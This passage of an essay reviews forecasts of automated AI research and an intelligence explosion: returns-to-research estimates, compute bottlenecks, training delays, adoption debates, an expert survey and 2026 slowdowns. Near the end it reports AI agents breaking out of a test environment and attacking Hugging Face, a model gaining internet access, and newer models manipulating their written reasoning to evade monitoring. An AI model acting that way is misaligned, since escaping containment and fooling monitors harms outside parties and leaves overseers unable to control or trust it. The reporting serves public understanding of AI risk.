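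The newer estimates that Chan and colleagues use come from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who studied three fields of AI research. Their central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9, with 90% intervals of 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7, and 1.1 to 3.2, of which only the last excludes a fizzle.

Even these intervals may be too narrow. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting the people who had published in a field. If outsiders made important contributions and their numbers grew at a different rate, the estimate is wrong. Growth in computing is another likely source of error. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, improves efficiency a great deal in large models but only a little in small ones. Crediting the whole gain to researchers makes r too high for a world in which computing has stopped growing.

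### A year's progress in five weeks

Chan and colleagues use the average of Ho and Whitfill's estimates to calculate how quickly progress would accelerate after full automation. Their model is

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

- A is the quality of the software, and dA/dt is how fast it is rising.
- E is research labour, which grows in proportion to A once AI does all the work.
- λ measures how much extra labour speeds up progress, and averages 1.40.
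- β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find, and averages 1.01.

In this model r is λ/β, or about 1.39. The calculation has four steps.

1. Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β) = 2^0.39, or 1.31.
2. The next doubling therefore takes about 76% as long.
3. A tenfold increase in the pace takes log₂(10) / 0.39, or about 8.5 doublings.
4. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take 4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) / (1 − 0.76), or about 17 months.

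At that point, a year's worth of AI progress at today's rate would take about five weeks. Progress would reach this speed only at the end of the 17 months. Nine doublings would take about 40 months at the current pace, so the average over the period would be 2.4 times the current rate. The formula cannot hold for long afterwards, since it implies infinitely good software about two months later. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that such models break down in the limit, because researchers have to solve some problems in sequence and hardware speed is limited.

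The calculation starts from 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long software improvements take to double training efficiency. This is a cautious starting point because it leaves out any sudden jump when millions of AI researchers start work.

The value of λ, 1.40, is much less cautious. It implies that twice as many researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast. Economists usually expect less than a doubling, because people working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. If λ were 1 and r stayed at 1.39, each doubling would take 82% as long as the last, and reaching a tenfold pace would take about 23 months. With λ at 0.7, it would take about 32 months. The choice of λ therefore changes the timing by months or about a year, but doesn't determine whether progress accelerates.

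Whether the pace keeps accelerating depends on the value of r. If fixed hardware lowered r by a third, from 1.39 to 0.93, the pace would fall from the start and never reach ten times today's. Chan and colleagues list this possible error but do not correct for it, and they make the tenfold result conditional on r staying at the estimated levels and no other bottleneck appearing. The calculation assumes the argument's premises rather than testing them, so the 17 months is what would happen if those premises were true.

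Chan and colleagues think the possibility is serious enough to act on now. They want governments to find out how far AI companies have automated their research, to develop ways of slowing or steering an explosion, and to prepare society for one. Their main reasons are that the stakes are high and that there might be little time to act once an explosion began.

### Can more thinking replace more chips?

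Researchers have to test most ideas on chips, and a software intelligence explosion by definition adds none. The answer to this objection depends on the elasticity of substitution, written σ, which measures how easily research labour can take the place of experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use a standard economic formula for combining the two:

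F = (γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

- F is effective research effort.
- K is the compute available for experiments, and L is research labour.
- γ is the weight of compute, between 0 and 1.

If σ is above 1, labour and compute are substitutes, and a company can make up for a shortage of chips with more labour. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and each is of little use without the other. If σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ), which with equal weights is the square-root rule used above to interpret Anthropic's acceleration. The table keeps compute fixed and gives labour and compute equal weights.

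| Research labour | Effort if σ = 0.5 | Effort if σ = 1 | Effort if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times | 4.3 times |
| 100 times | 2 times | 10 times | 30 times |
| 10,000 times | 2 times | 100 times | 2,550 times |

With σ at 0.5, adding AI researchers can at most double the research effort. An explosion would then require improvements to get easier to find as software gets better, and so quickly that a fixed team of people could have caused an explosion on its own. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible. If σ is above 1, an explosion requires the familiar condition that r exceed 1.

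In the case in between, where σ is exactly 1, research keeps accelerating only if r multiplied by labour's weight exceeds 1. That requires an r above 2 under the square-root rule, or above 1.8 with Greenblatt's weight of 0.55 for labour. Ho and Whitfill's average r of 1.39 is below both thresholds. Someone who uses these rules to estimate how much AI has sped up research should therefore expect a fizzle at fixed hardware, unless better software also reduces the compute that experiments need.

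Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded to changing prices between 2014 and 2024. Computing became far cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and the companies bought so much more of it that its share of their spending rose, as happens when one input can replace the other. The estimate was σ = 2.58, well within the range where an explosion is possible.

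They then replaced raw compute with the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. Computation got cheaper, but the largest models grew so fast that the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on these experiments, which suggests that they could not easily do without them. The resulting estimate was σ = −0.10. The theory does not allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

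The same rise in spending on compute supports opposite conclusions, depending on whether researchers need a certain amount of computing or a certain number of large experiments. Whitfill and Wu do not choose between these assumptions. The data for raw compute are better, but adding the size of the largest models to the analysis reversed the result, which should not have happened if the raw-compute assumption were correct.

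Both estimates rest on weak data, with 27 observations that each cover one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had a figure for the split between research and training compute only for OpenAI in 2024, reportedly one to three, and applied that ratio to every company and year. This assumption matters most for the second estimate, where it amounts to assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed. Because the data come from companies run by people, they are also a poor guide to what would happen if labour grew a thousandfold while the number of chips stayed the same.

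Eth and Davidson reply that better software also reduces the compute that experiments need. If a model the size of GPT-3 could be trained on a laptop, every researcher with a laptop could run GPT-3-sized experiments. That helps if small experiments remain informative. But if a company uses the efficiency gain to build a larger flagship model, and its experiments have to grow in proportion, it can't run any more of them than before.

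A second reply is that researchers can learn about large models from small ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing. But in Whitfill and Wu's model, experimenting at a thousandth of full size gives a company a one-time gain of a thousand times as many useful experiments. To keep research accelerating, AI would have to keep improving at drawing conclusions from small experiments.

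That may be possible, because a large AI workforce could put far more thought into each experiment. It could find bugs before a run starts, stop the run as soon as the result is clear, and compare that result with every earlier one. It could also concentrate on work that needs little computing, such as better tools and instructions for existing models. Eth and Davidson suggest that AI might abandon machine learning for methods that need no training. This is much more speculative, since for decades the methods that used the most computing have tended to work best.

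The shortage of chips is the most serious challenge to the argument, because it can prevent an explosion even if AI does all of the research and r is well above 1 by the usual estimates.

### Waiting for the next model

Training a leading model can take three months or more. If every improvement had to go into a new model trained from scratch, a company could produce only about four generations a year, however fast its AI researchers worked.

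The earlier toy model shows how much this matters. We can change the version that explodes, in which successive doublings need 2, 3, 4.5 papers and so on, so that the company can upgrade its AI researchers only once every three months.

| Month | Researchers with instant upgrades | Researchers with upgrades every three months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | 16 | 4 |
| 9 | No limit (reached in month 8) | 16 |
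| 12 | | 128 |
| 15 | | 2,048 |

Retraining removes the impossible leap to infinity and delays everything else, but growth still accelerates because each generation of researchers gets more done in its three months than the one before. Real delays would be somewhat worse than those in the table, because a training run mostly uses the methods known when it began, while each generation in the table can use everything discovered up to the day it starts work.

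Companies could also shorten the runs. Suppose AI researchers make training 30 times as efficient. The company could use a factor of three to finish the run in a third of the time and the remaining factor of ten to train a more capable model. If each run takes a fixed fraction k of the time of the last one, any number of runs fits into a limited period:

total time = length of the first run ÷ (1 − k)

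If the first training run takes two months, the runs take 20 months in total when each is 10% shorter than the last, and eight months when each is 25% shorter. Some of each improvement goes into shortening the runs, so ability grows more slowly. Davidson estimated that retraining would make the period between full automation and strongly superhuman AI up to three times as long.

A company can improve an existing model without starting a new training run, by training it further, giving it better tools or finding a cheaper way to run it. Chan and colleagues think it is unclear how far such methods can go, and they know of no direct evidence on how much slow processes like training runs would limit progress. On balance, this objection makes a sudden explosion less likely, but it is a weak reason to expect none.

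Training also needs data. Chan and colleagues say that internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028, and that people may have little to teach a superhuman system. In coding and mathematics, models already learn by attempting problems and having their answers checked. AI research could provide some of the same quick feedback, but a model learning biology from laboratory experiments would have to wait for the results.

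### How strong is the loop today?

Cunningham and colleagues ask under what conditions AI progress would keep accelerating even if a company's staff and chips stopped growing. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. In their model, full automation would not guarantee it, because diminishing returns or a bottleneck can cancel automation's effect. I. J. Good, by contrast, thought an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines. The model also allows acceleration to become self-sustaining before full automation, if AI assistance were strong enough.

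They express the condition in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, each of which has to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate from engineers' reported gains that each point has added about 9% since coding agents appeared. The index was recently rising by about 15 points a year. At 9% a point, a year's progress makes research 3.6 times as productive, while the condition requires about eight times.

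By this estimate, the loop exists but is too weak to sustain itself. METR later found that Anthropic's progress had nearly doubled in speed, but the company's staff and computing were still growing, so the two findings are compatible. Cunningham and colleagues call their calculation rough and see ample evidence that the gain per point has been rising, so they do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. The 9% could also be too high, since it comes from engineers' reports of their own productivity.

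## What automated research would change outside the laboratories

If AI took over AI research and made progress ten times as fast, the immediate result would be better models inside a handful of companies. People would have to turn those models into products, and hospitals, firms and governments would have to start using them, before anyone else felt the effects. A model might design a promising drug in a week, but testing it on patients would still take years. So people who agree about how fast AI will improve can disagree by decades about when it will transform medicine or the economy.

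Some forecasters expect superintelligent AI to get around such obstacles within a few years, while others expect the obstacles to limit the pace of change for decades. Some economists in between expect economic growth well above normal but far below what several people at AI companies predict.

### Getting round the obstacles

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) predicted that superhuman AI would change the world more within a decade than the Industrial Revolution did. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, their group, the AI Futures Project, explains why it expects such fast effects. It argues that adoption inside an AI company takes almost no time, because the company can use its newest model for research without waiting for a regulator and its staff are unusually good at using AI. Once the company has a superintelligence, the AI can help remove obstacles elsewhere,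 for example by influencing officials to cut red tape.

On this view, the AI companies, the government and the military are the users that matter most. If they adopt AI quickly, a cautious hospital's refusal to do so makes little difference. Many individuals also start using AI without waiting for their employers. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. These figures measure how many people use AI but not how much they rely on it, since a doctor who asks a chatbot to look for mistakes in a treatment plan still chooses the treatment.

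Tadepalli's objection is the harder problem for this view. Automating AI research may not be enough, because AI companies have plenty of data about their own work but little about farms or factories. CSET calls the missing information "last-mile" data, and gives the example of OpenAI engineers who worked directly with farmers in Iowa during a project with the tractor maker John Deere. If every industry needs that kind of effort, large effects elsewhere will lag behind the automation of AI research.

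Many fields also depend on experiments that must be done one after another, because each result determines what to try next. Suppose a materials science problem takes eight rounds of work, each with one month of thinking and three months in the laboratory. An AI that thinks instantly would cut the project from 32 months to 24.

The AI Futures Project replies that AI will learn to manage with less data. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, but a teenager can learn to drive in a few months, so the delay came from the software rather than from a limit on how fast something can learn to drive. This is a good answer to the problem of missing data, though the teenager has also had about sixteen years' experience of the physical world. It is less convincing about slow experiments, because a learner driver sees the result of a mistake within seconds, while a drug's side effects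 can take years to appear. Simulations and automated laboratories could shorten some experiments, but CSET notes that it isn't yet clear how well they will work in different fields.

### The pace of organisations

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the main alternative. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. They separate AI methods, such as language models, from the applications people build with them and from the decision to adopt those applications. Each moves at its own speed. Faster research speeds up methods, but Narayanan and Kapoor expect the economic and social effects to take decades.

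Much of their evidence, which the AI Futures Project quotes at length in its reply, comes from decisions where mistakes do serious harm. They studied about 50 uses of machine learning to predict what individuals will do, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most relied on decades-old statistical methods, largely because complex models are harder to test for safety. One hospital tool for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, looked accurate in its maker's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. They also point out that 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but its use accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours.

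The AI Futures Project objects that these examples come from the most cautious users and from an older kind of AI. A hospital had to buy a sepsis tool, connect it to its systems and train its doctors, whereas anyone can open a chatbot. The objection would be stronger still if an AI could learn a new job as well as a person can, because organisations already know how to take on new staff and would hardly need to redesign themselves to use it.

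Narayanan and Kapoor largely accept this, but doubt that such an AI will exist soon. They discuss it with three of the *AI 2027* forecasters in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Asterisk, November 2025), which defines "strong AGI" as a system that can learn, adapt and work independently at least as well as top humans. Both sides agree that AI will be a fairly normal technology until strong AGI exists, and that a strong AGI in use within ten years would not be normal at all. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that building one will require real-world feedback, which would limit the pace however good a company's internal research became. The *AI 2027* forecasters expect automated research to be enough.

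Automated AI research would therefore test both views. Narayanan and Kapoor have acknowledged that their whole thesis might be wrong, and is more likely to be if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

One prediction in the joint essay already looks too cautious. Both sides thought that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently. Less than a year after the essay, OpenAI's model was settling open mathematical problems, in most cases from a single prompt. The prediction may hold up better in biology, which, unlike mathematics, needs laboratories, but even the side that expected faster change underestimated AI.

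Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, restate the position after a year of fast progress. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take automated AI research seriously, but still think that human and organisational change will determine how soon society feels the effects. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's abilities on verifiable and open-ended tasks. In their first tests of agents on open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers.

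Those rejections fit Epoch AI's finding that models could not do its staff's research to the required standard. They are good evidence of a gap, but showing that the gap is growing would take repeated tests over several generations of models. Kapoor and colleagues plan to run such tests regularly.

Kapoor and colleagues have also become more practical about obstacles. If clinical trials would keep AI from curing diseases quickly, for example, they ask whether computer simulation or different rules could make the trials faster. If such reforms worked, the effects of AI would arrive sooner than the history of earlier technologies suggests, even without a superintelligence to force the change.

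### Growth from ordinary work

In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue that AI will create most of its economic value by automating work across the economy. Many people in the AI industry instead expect its main economic effect to come from speeding up research. Erdil and Barnett point out that research and development has historically contributed only about a fifth of labour productivity growth. They also think a researcher's job is harder to automate than it looks, because much of it requires acting independently, handling images as well as text, and staying coherent over a long project. By the time AI can do all this, it should also be able to do most other jobs, which are worth far more in total.

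If they are right, automated AI research won't suddenly change everything, because AI would already be spreading through offices and factories by then, and most of the growth would come from that. Their argument doesn't rule out very fast growth, which broad automation could still produce.

One weakness of Erdil and Barnett's argument is that AI companies may automate their own work first. These companies have the best data about that work and the strongest reason to try, and their agents are already much better at code than at most office work. The historical figure of a fifth also comes from a time when researchers were scarce, so it is a poor guide to the value of millions of automated ones. Erdil and Barnett can answer that writing code is only part of research. The tests of 2026 support them, since agents that ran experiments better than experts were still poor at judging which projects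 were worthwhile. But a company could build a system that does every part of AI research and still can't run a warehouse, and their argument works only if general ability comes at about the same time as automated research.

The economists Moll and Imas make a separate case for gradual change in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026). They think an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening and will continue, but they consider economic growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They suggest 4 to 5% as a more reasonable expectation for advanced economies. They contrast this with forecasts by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei; the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas; and Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote the essay *Situational Awareness*. Anthropic's economic model reaches double-digit growth only in its "extreme" scenario.

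A rough calculation shows how much these forecasts differ. Suppose the economy would grow by 2% a year without AI. If AI does a share f of today's work at no cost, and the people and machines it frees move to the remaining work, output rises by a factor of 1/(1 − f). This is Amdahl's law applied to a whole economy. The last column gives the share of work AI would have to take over within ten years to produce each growth rate.

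| Forecast | Growth per year | Size of economy after ten years | Share of work AI must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect from AI | 2% | 1.2 times | 0% |
| Moll and Imas | 4.5% (middle of range) | 1.6 times | 22% |
| Amodei | 12.5% (middle of range) | 3.2 times | 62% |
| Aschenbrenner | 30% | 14 times | 91% |
| Douglas | 100% | 1,024 times | 99.9% |

The calculation leaves out new products and the possibility that AI-run factories build more machines, both of which would lower the required share. It also treats AI's work as free and assumes that displaced people find other work immediately, and both assumptions make its estimate of that share too low. Even so, it shows why fast growth in a few industries isn't enough to make the whole economy grow fast. If AI made all software free tomorrow, people would still need houses, meals and nursing care, and the economy could grow only as fast as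 it could provide more of those.

Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* objects that most economists who study AI leave out recursive self-improvement. In many growth models where AI can do every task, output grows by 20% a year or more, and in some it becomes infinite. The table is consistent with this, because the limit on output disappears as the share approaches 100%.

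That criticism is fair for much of the field, but Moll and Imas allow for an explosion in capabilities. They dispute how quickly it would reach the rest of the economy, and expect "long and variable lags". A model that assumes full automation covers what happens afterwards, but not how long it takes to get there. Going from 22% to 91% of all work would require machines that can build, cook and care for people, and enough factories to make them.

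Hong and colleagues observe that AI's economic impact so far seems to be growing more slowly than its benchmark scores. One reason is that benchmarks often compare new models with older ones rather than with the people whose jobs the models might do.

### What a workshop and a survey found

CSET brought people with these opposing views together in July 2025 for a closed day-and-a-half workshop. The participants came from leading AI companies, government, universities and civil society, and included Kapoor and Thomas Larsen, one of the *AI 2027* forecasters. They discussed how AI contributes to AI research, where that might lead and what signs to watch for. CSET published the results in January 2026.

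The participants kept talking past each other because they had different ideas about how automation works. Besides the explosion, the fizzle and the limit set by Amdahl's law, CSET describes an "expanding pie", in which further progress needs a new kind of human contribution each time AI takes over a task.

Evidence rarely settles which picture is right, because each side can explain away the other's examples. In 2025, models still had trouble operating a mouse and keyboard. People who expected slow progress could see this as a sign of limited intelligence, while people who expected fast progress could blame poor software tools that someone would soon fix. When AI automated more tasks, those who expected slow progress could reply that these tasks were unusually easy to describe and check.

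Despite this, the participants broadly agreed that an intelligence explosion is possible and that people should prepare for one now. They worried that research might accelerate enormously in secret, with few visible effects until a company began using the resulting systems outside the company. They did not settle on strong policy recommendations, but generally favoured more disclosure by AI companies. They disagreed about whether disclosure should be compulsory, since some with government experience thought strict rules might make companies share less than they already did informally.

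A small survey from the same summer shows more clearly where the disagreement lies. Working with the Forecasting Research Institute, METR (2025) asked eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters how likely AI progress was to become three times as fast, and how likely extreme events would be if it did.

The survey defined the threefold acceleration as effective compute growing at least as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. The extreme events included the world's energy consumption doubling or halving within a year, and disasters on the scale of COVID-19. Participants first gave unconditional estimates, then estimates that assumed AI had passed various tests.

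| Question | Experts (median) | Superforecasters (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold acceleration | 20% | 8% |
| Threefold acceleration, if AI beats human researchers on month-long open-ended projects | 20.5% | 18% |
| Each extreme event | Over 18% | Under 0.5% |

If AI succeeded on month-long projects, the experts and superforecasters would almost agree about acceleration, mainly because the superforecasters would change their forecasts. Success on the day-long tasks in RE-Bench would change the forecasts little, because many participants already expected it by 2027. The expert group thought a threefold acceleration would be more likely than not if a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, but some superforecasters were much more sceptical.

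Experts and superforecasters still disagreed about extreme events when METR told them to assume a threefold or tenfold acceleration. Both groups raised their estimates by similar proportions, but the experts had started much higher. If everyone had tripled their estimate, for example, an expert would have gone from 18% to 54% and a superforecaster from 0.5% to 1.5%. The experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that artificial general intelligence had arrived, and expected it to change energy use massively. The superforecasters were divided about what the acceleration would mean, and pointed to physical limits and human intervention.

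There were only 18 participants, so replacing one or two of them could have changed these medians considerably. METR calls the results suggestive, and the experts were not a representative sample of the field. Neither group has a clearly better record on this kind of question. Superforecasters badly underestimated AI's progress, but most forecasters correctly predicted that it would have had little effect on GDP by now.

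For the part about acceleration to hold, progress would have to average three times the old pace over 2027 and 2028, the last two-year period that counts. METR's October 2026 estimate for Anthropic was 1.9 times, but on a different scale and against a different baseline.

### Slowing down on purpose

The superforecasters' point about people intervening has become more important since the survey. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* projects that the main trends behind AI will continue until 2030. It lists tighter regulation, which would slow progress, and automated research, which would speed it up, among the most credible reasons the trends might change. In 2026 the prospect of automated research became a reason to slow AI progress.

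In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the pace of automated AI development. They argued that competition makes it hard for any company or country to slow down alone. OpenAI and Anthropic have since slowed down on their own for short periods.

*OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused some training of its latest models after a swarm of its agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models again from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access.

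Between the two pauses, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for voluntary slowdowns to become commonplace until companies share a set of safety standards. His main concern was monitoring. Companies check for bad behaviour partly by reading the reasoning a model writes out as it works, but newer models can manipulate that text or finish some complex tasks without writing any. He therefore expects confidence in monitoring to limit progress more and more often. But he also gave a reason to keep training much smarter models quickly, which is that people will need them to build defences. Kahn calls this circular, because the answer to dangerous AI becomes more powerful AI. Pachocki's two positions are compatible if a company can build useful defences with models it can still monitor, though his own account suggests that this is getting harder.

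In September, Amodei (2026) similarly wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models so that work on preventing harm can keep up. On 30 November he announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He gave better security and alignment as the main reasons and said that no incident prompted the delay (reproduced in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before it uses each new frontier model for capabilities research. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days.

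Forecasters have estimated how much time such measures would gain. The first, third and fourth rows below come from Lifland's *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026). Gould and Bostock ran the AI Futures Project's latest model separately in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026). The estimate for a limit on computing comes from Larsen and Dean's *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026).

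| Measure | What it delays | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 14-day wait for every new model | SAR, then TED-AI | About 2 weeks, then 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | SAR, then TED-AI | About 2 months, then 3.5 to 5 months |
| 60-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 126 days |
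| 15% cap on computing for capabilities research, from January 2027 | Intelligence explosion | About a year |

Anthropic's six-week postponement of a training run delays progress by only a few days because research continues. Its staff and agents can keep finding better methods to use when training starts. A waiting period has a larger effect because it applies to every generation of models and slows the research that leads to the next one. Even then, researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

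Lifland thinks two to three days is slightly too low. The figure covers only the pretraining delay, and a commenter on StanislavKrym's post points out that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety. The estimates in the table are not independent, since they all come from the AI Futures Project or its model. That model also did not predict Anthropic's acceleration, so the order of the measures is more reliable than the number of days.

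Amodei calls six weeks very substantial, because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. This is consistent with Lifland's estimate, since Anthropic could lose much of its lead over a competitor while the date when anyone builds dangerous AI hardly changes.

Amodei and Lifland disagree more seriously about how much time people need. Amodei has argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but opposes stopping altogether because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years of slower progress, far longer than America's lead over China, and so requires an international agreement. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate one. The AI Futures Project's July plan, described in Axios' *First look* (2026), would delay superintelligence until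 2040.

People who expect slow change see different dangers. Narayanan and Kapoor warned in a 2025 essay that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. They would rather help society withstand attacks and accidents. Kapoor and colleagues now accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, but they object to preserving existing institutions for their own sake.

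The pauses of 2026 were too short to explain why forecasters disagree. In August, Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median dates for an Automated Coder were more than two years apart, while no waiting period in the table would delay AI by as much as half a year. A cap on computing or an international agreement could matter as much as the technical disputes. If governments held back superintelligence until 2040, hospitals, firms and regulators would have about 13 more years to adapt, and the change might be much more gradual even if the *AI 2027* forecasters are right about what the technology can do.
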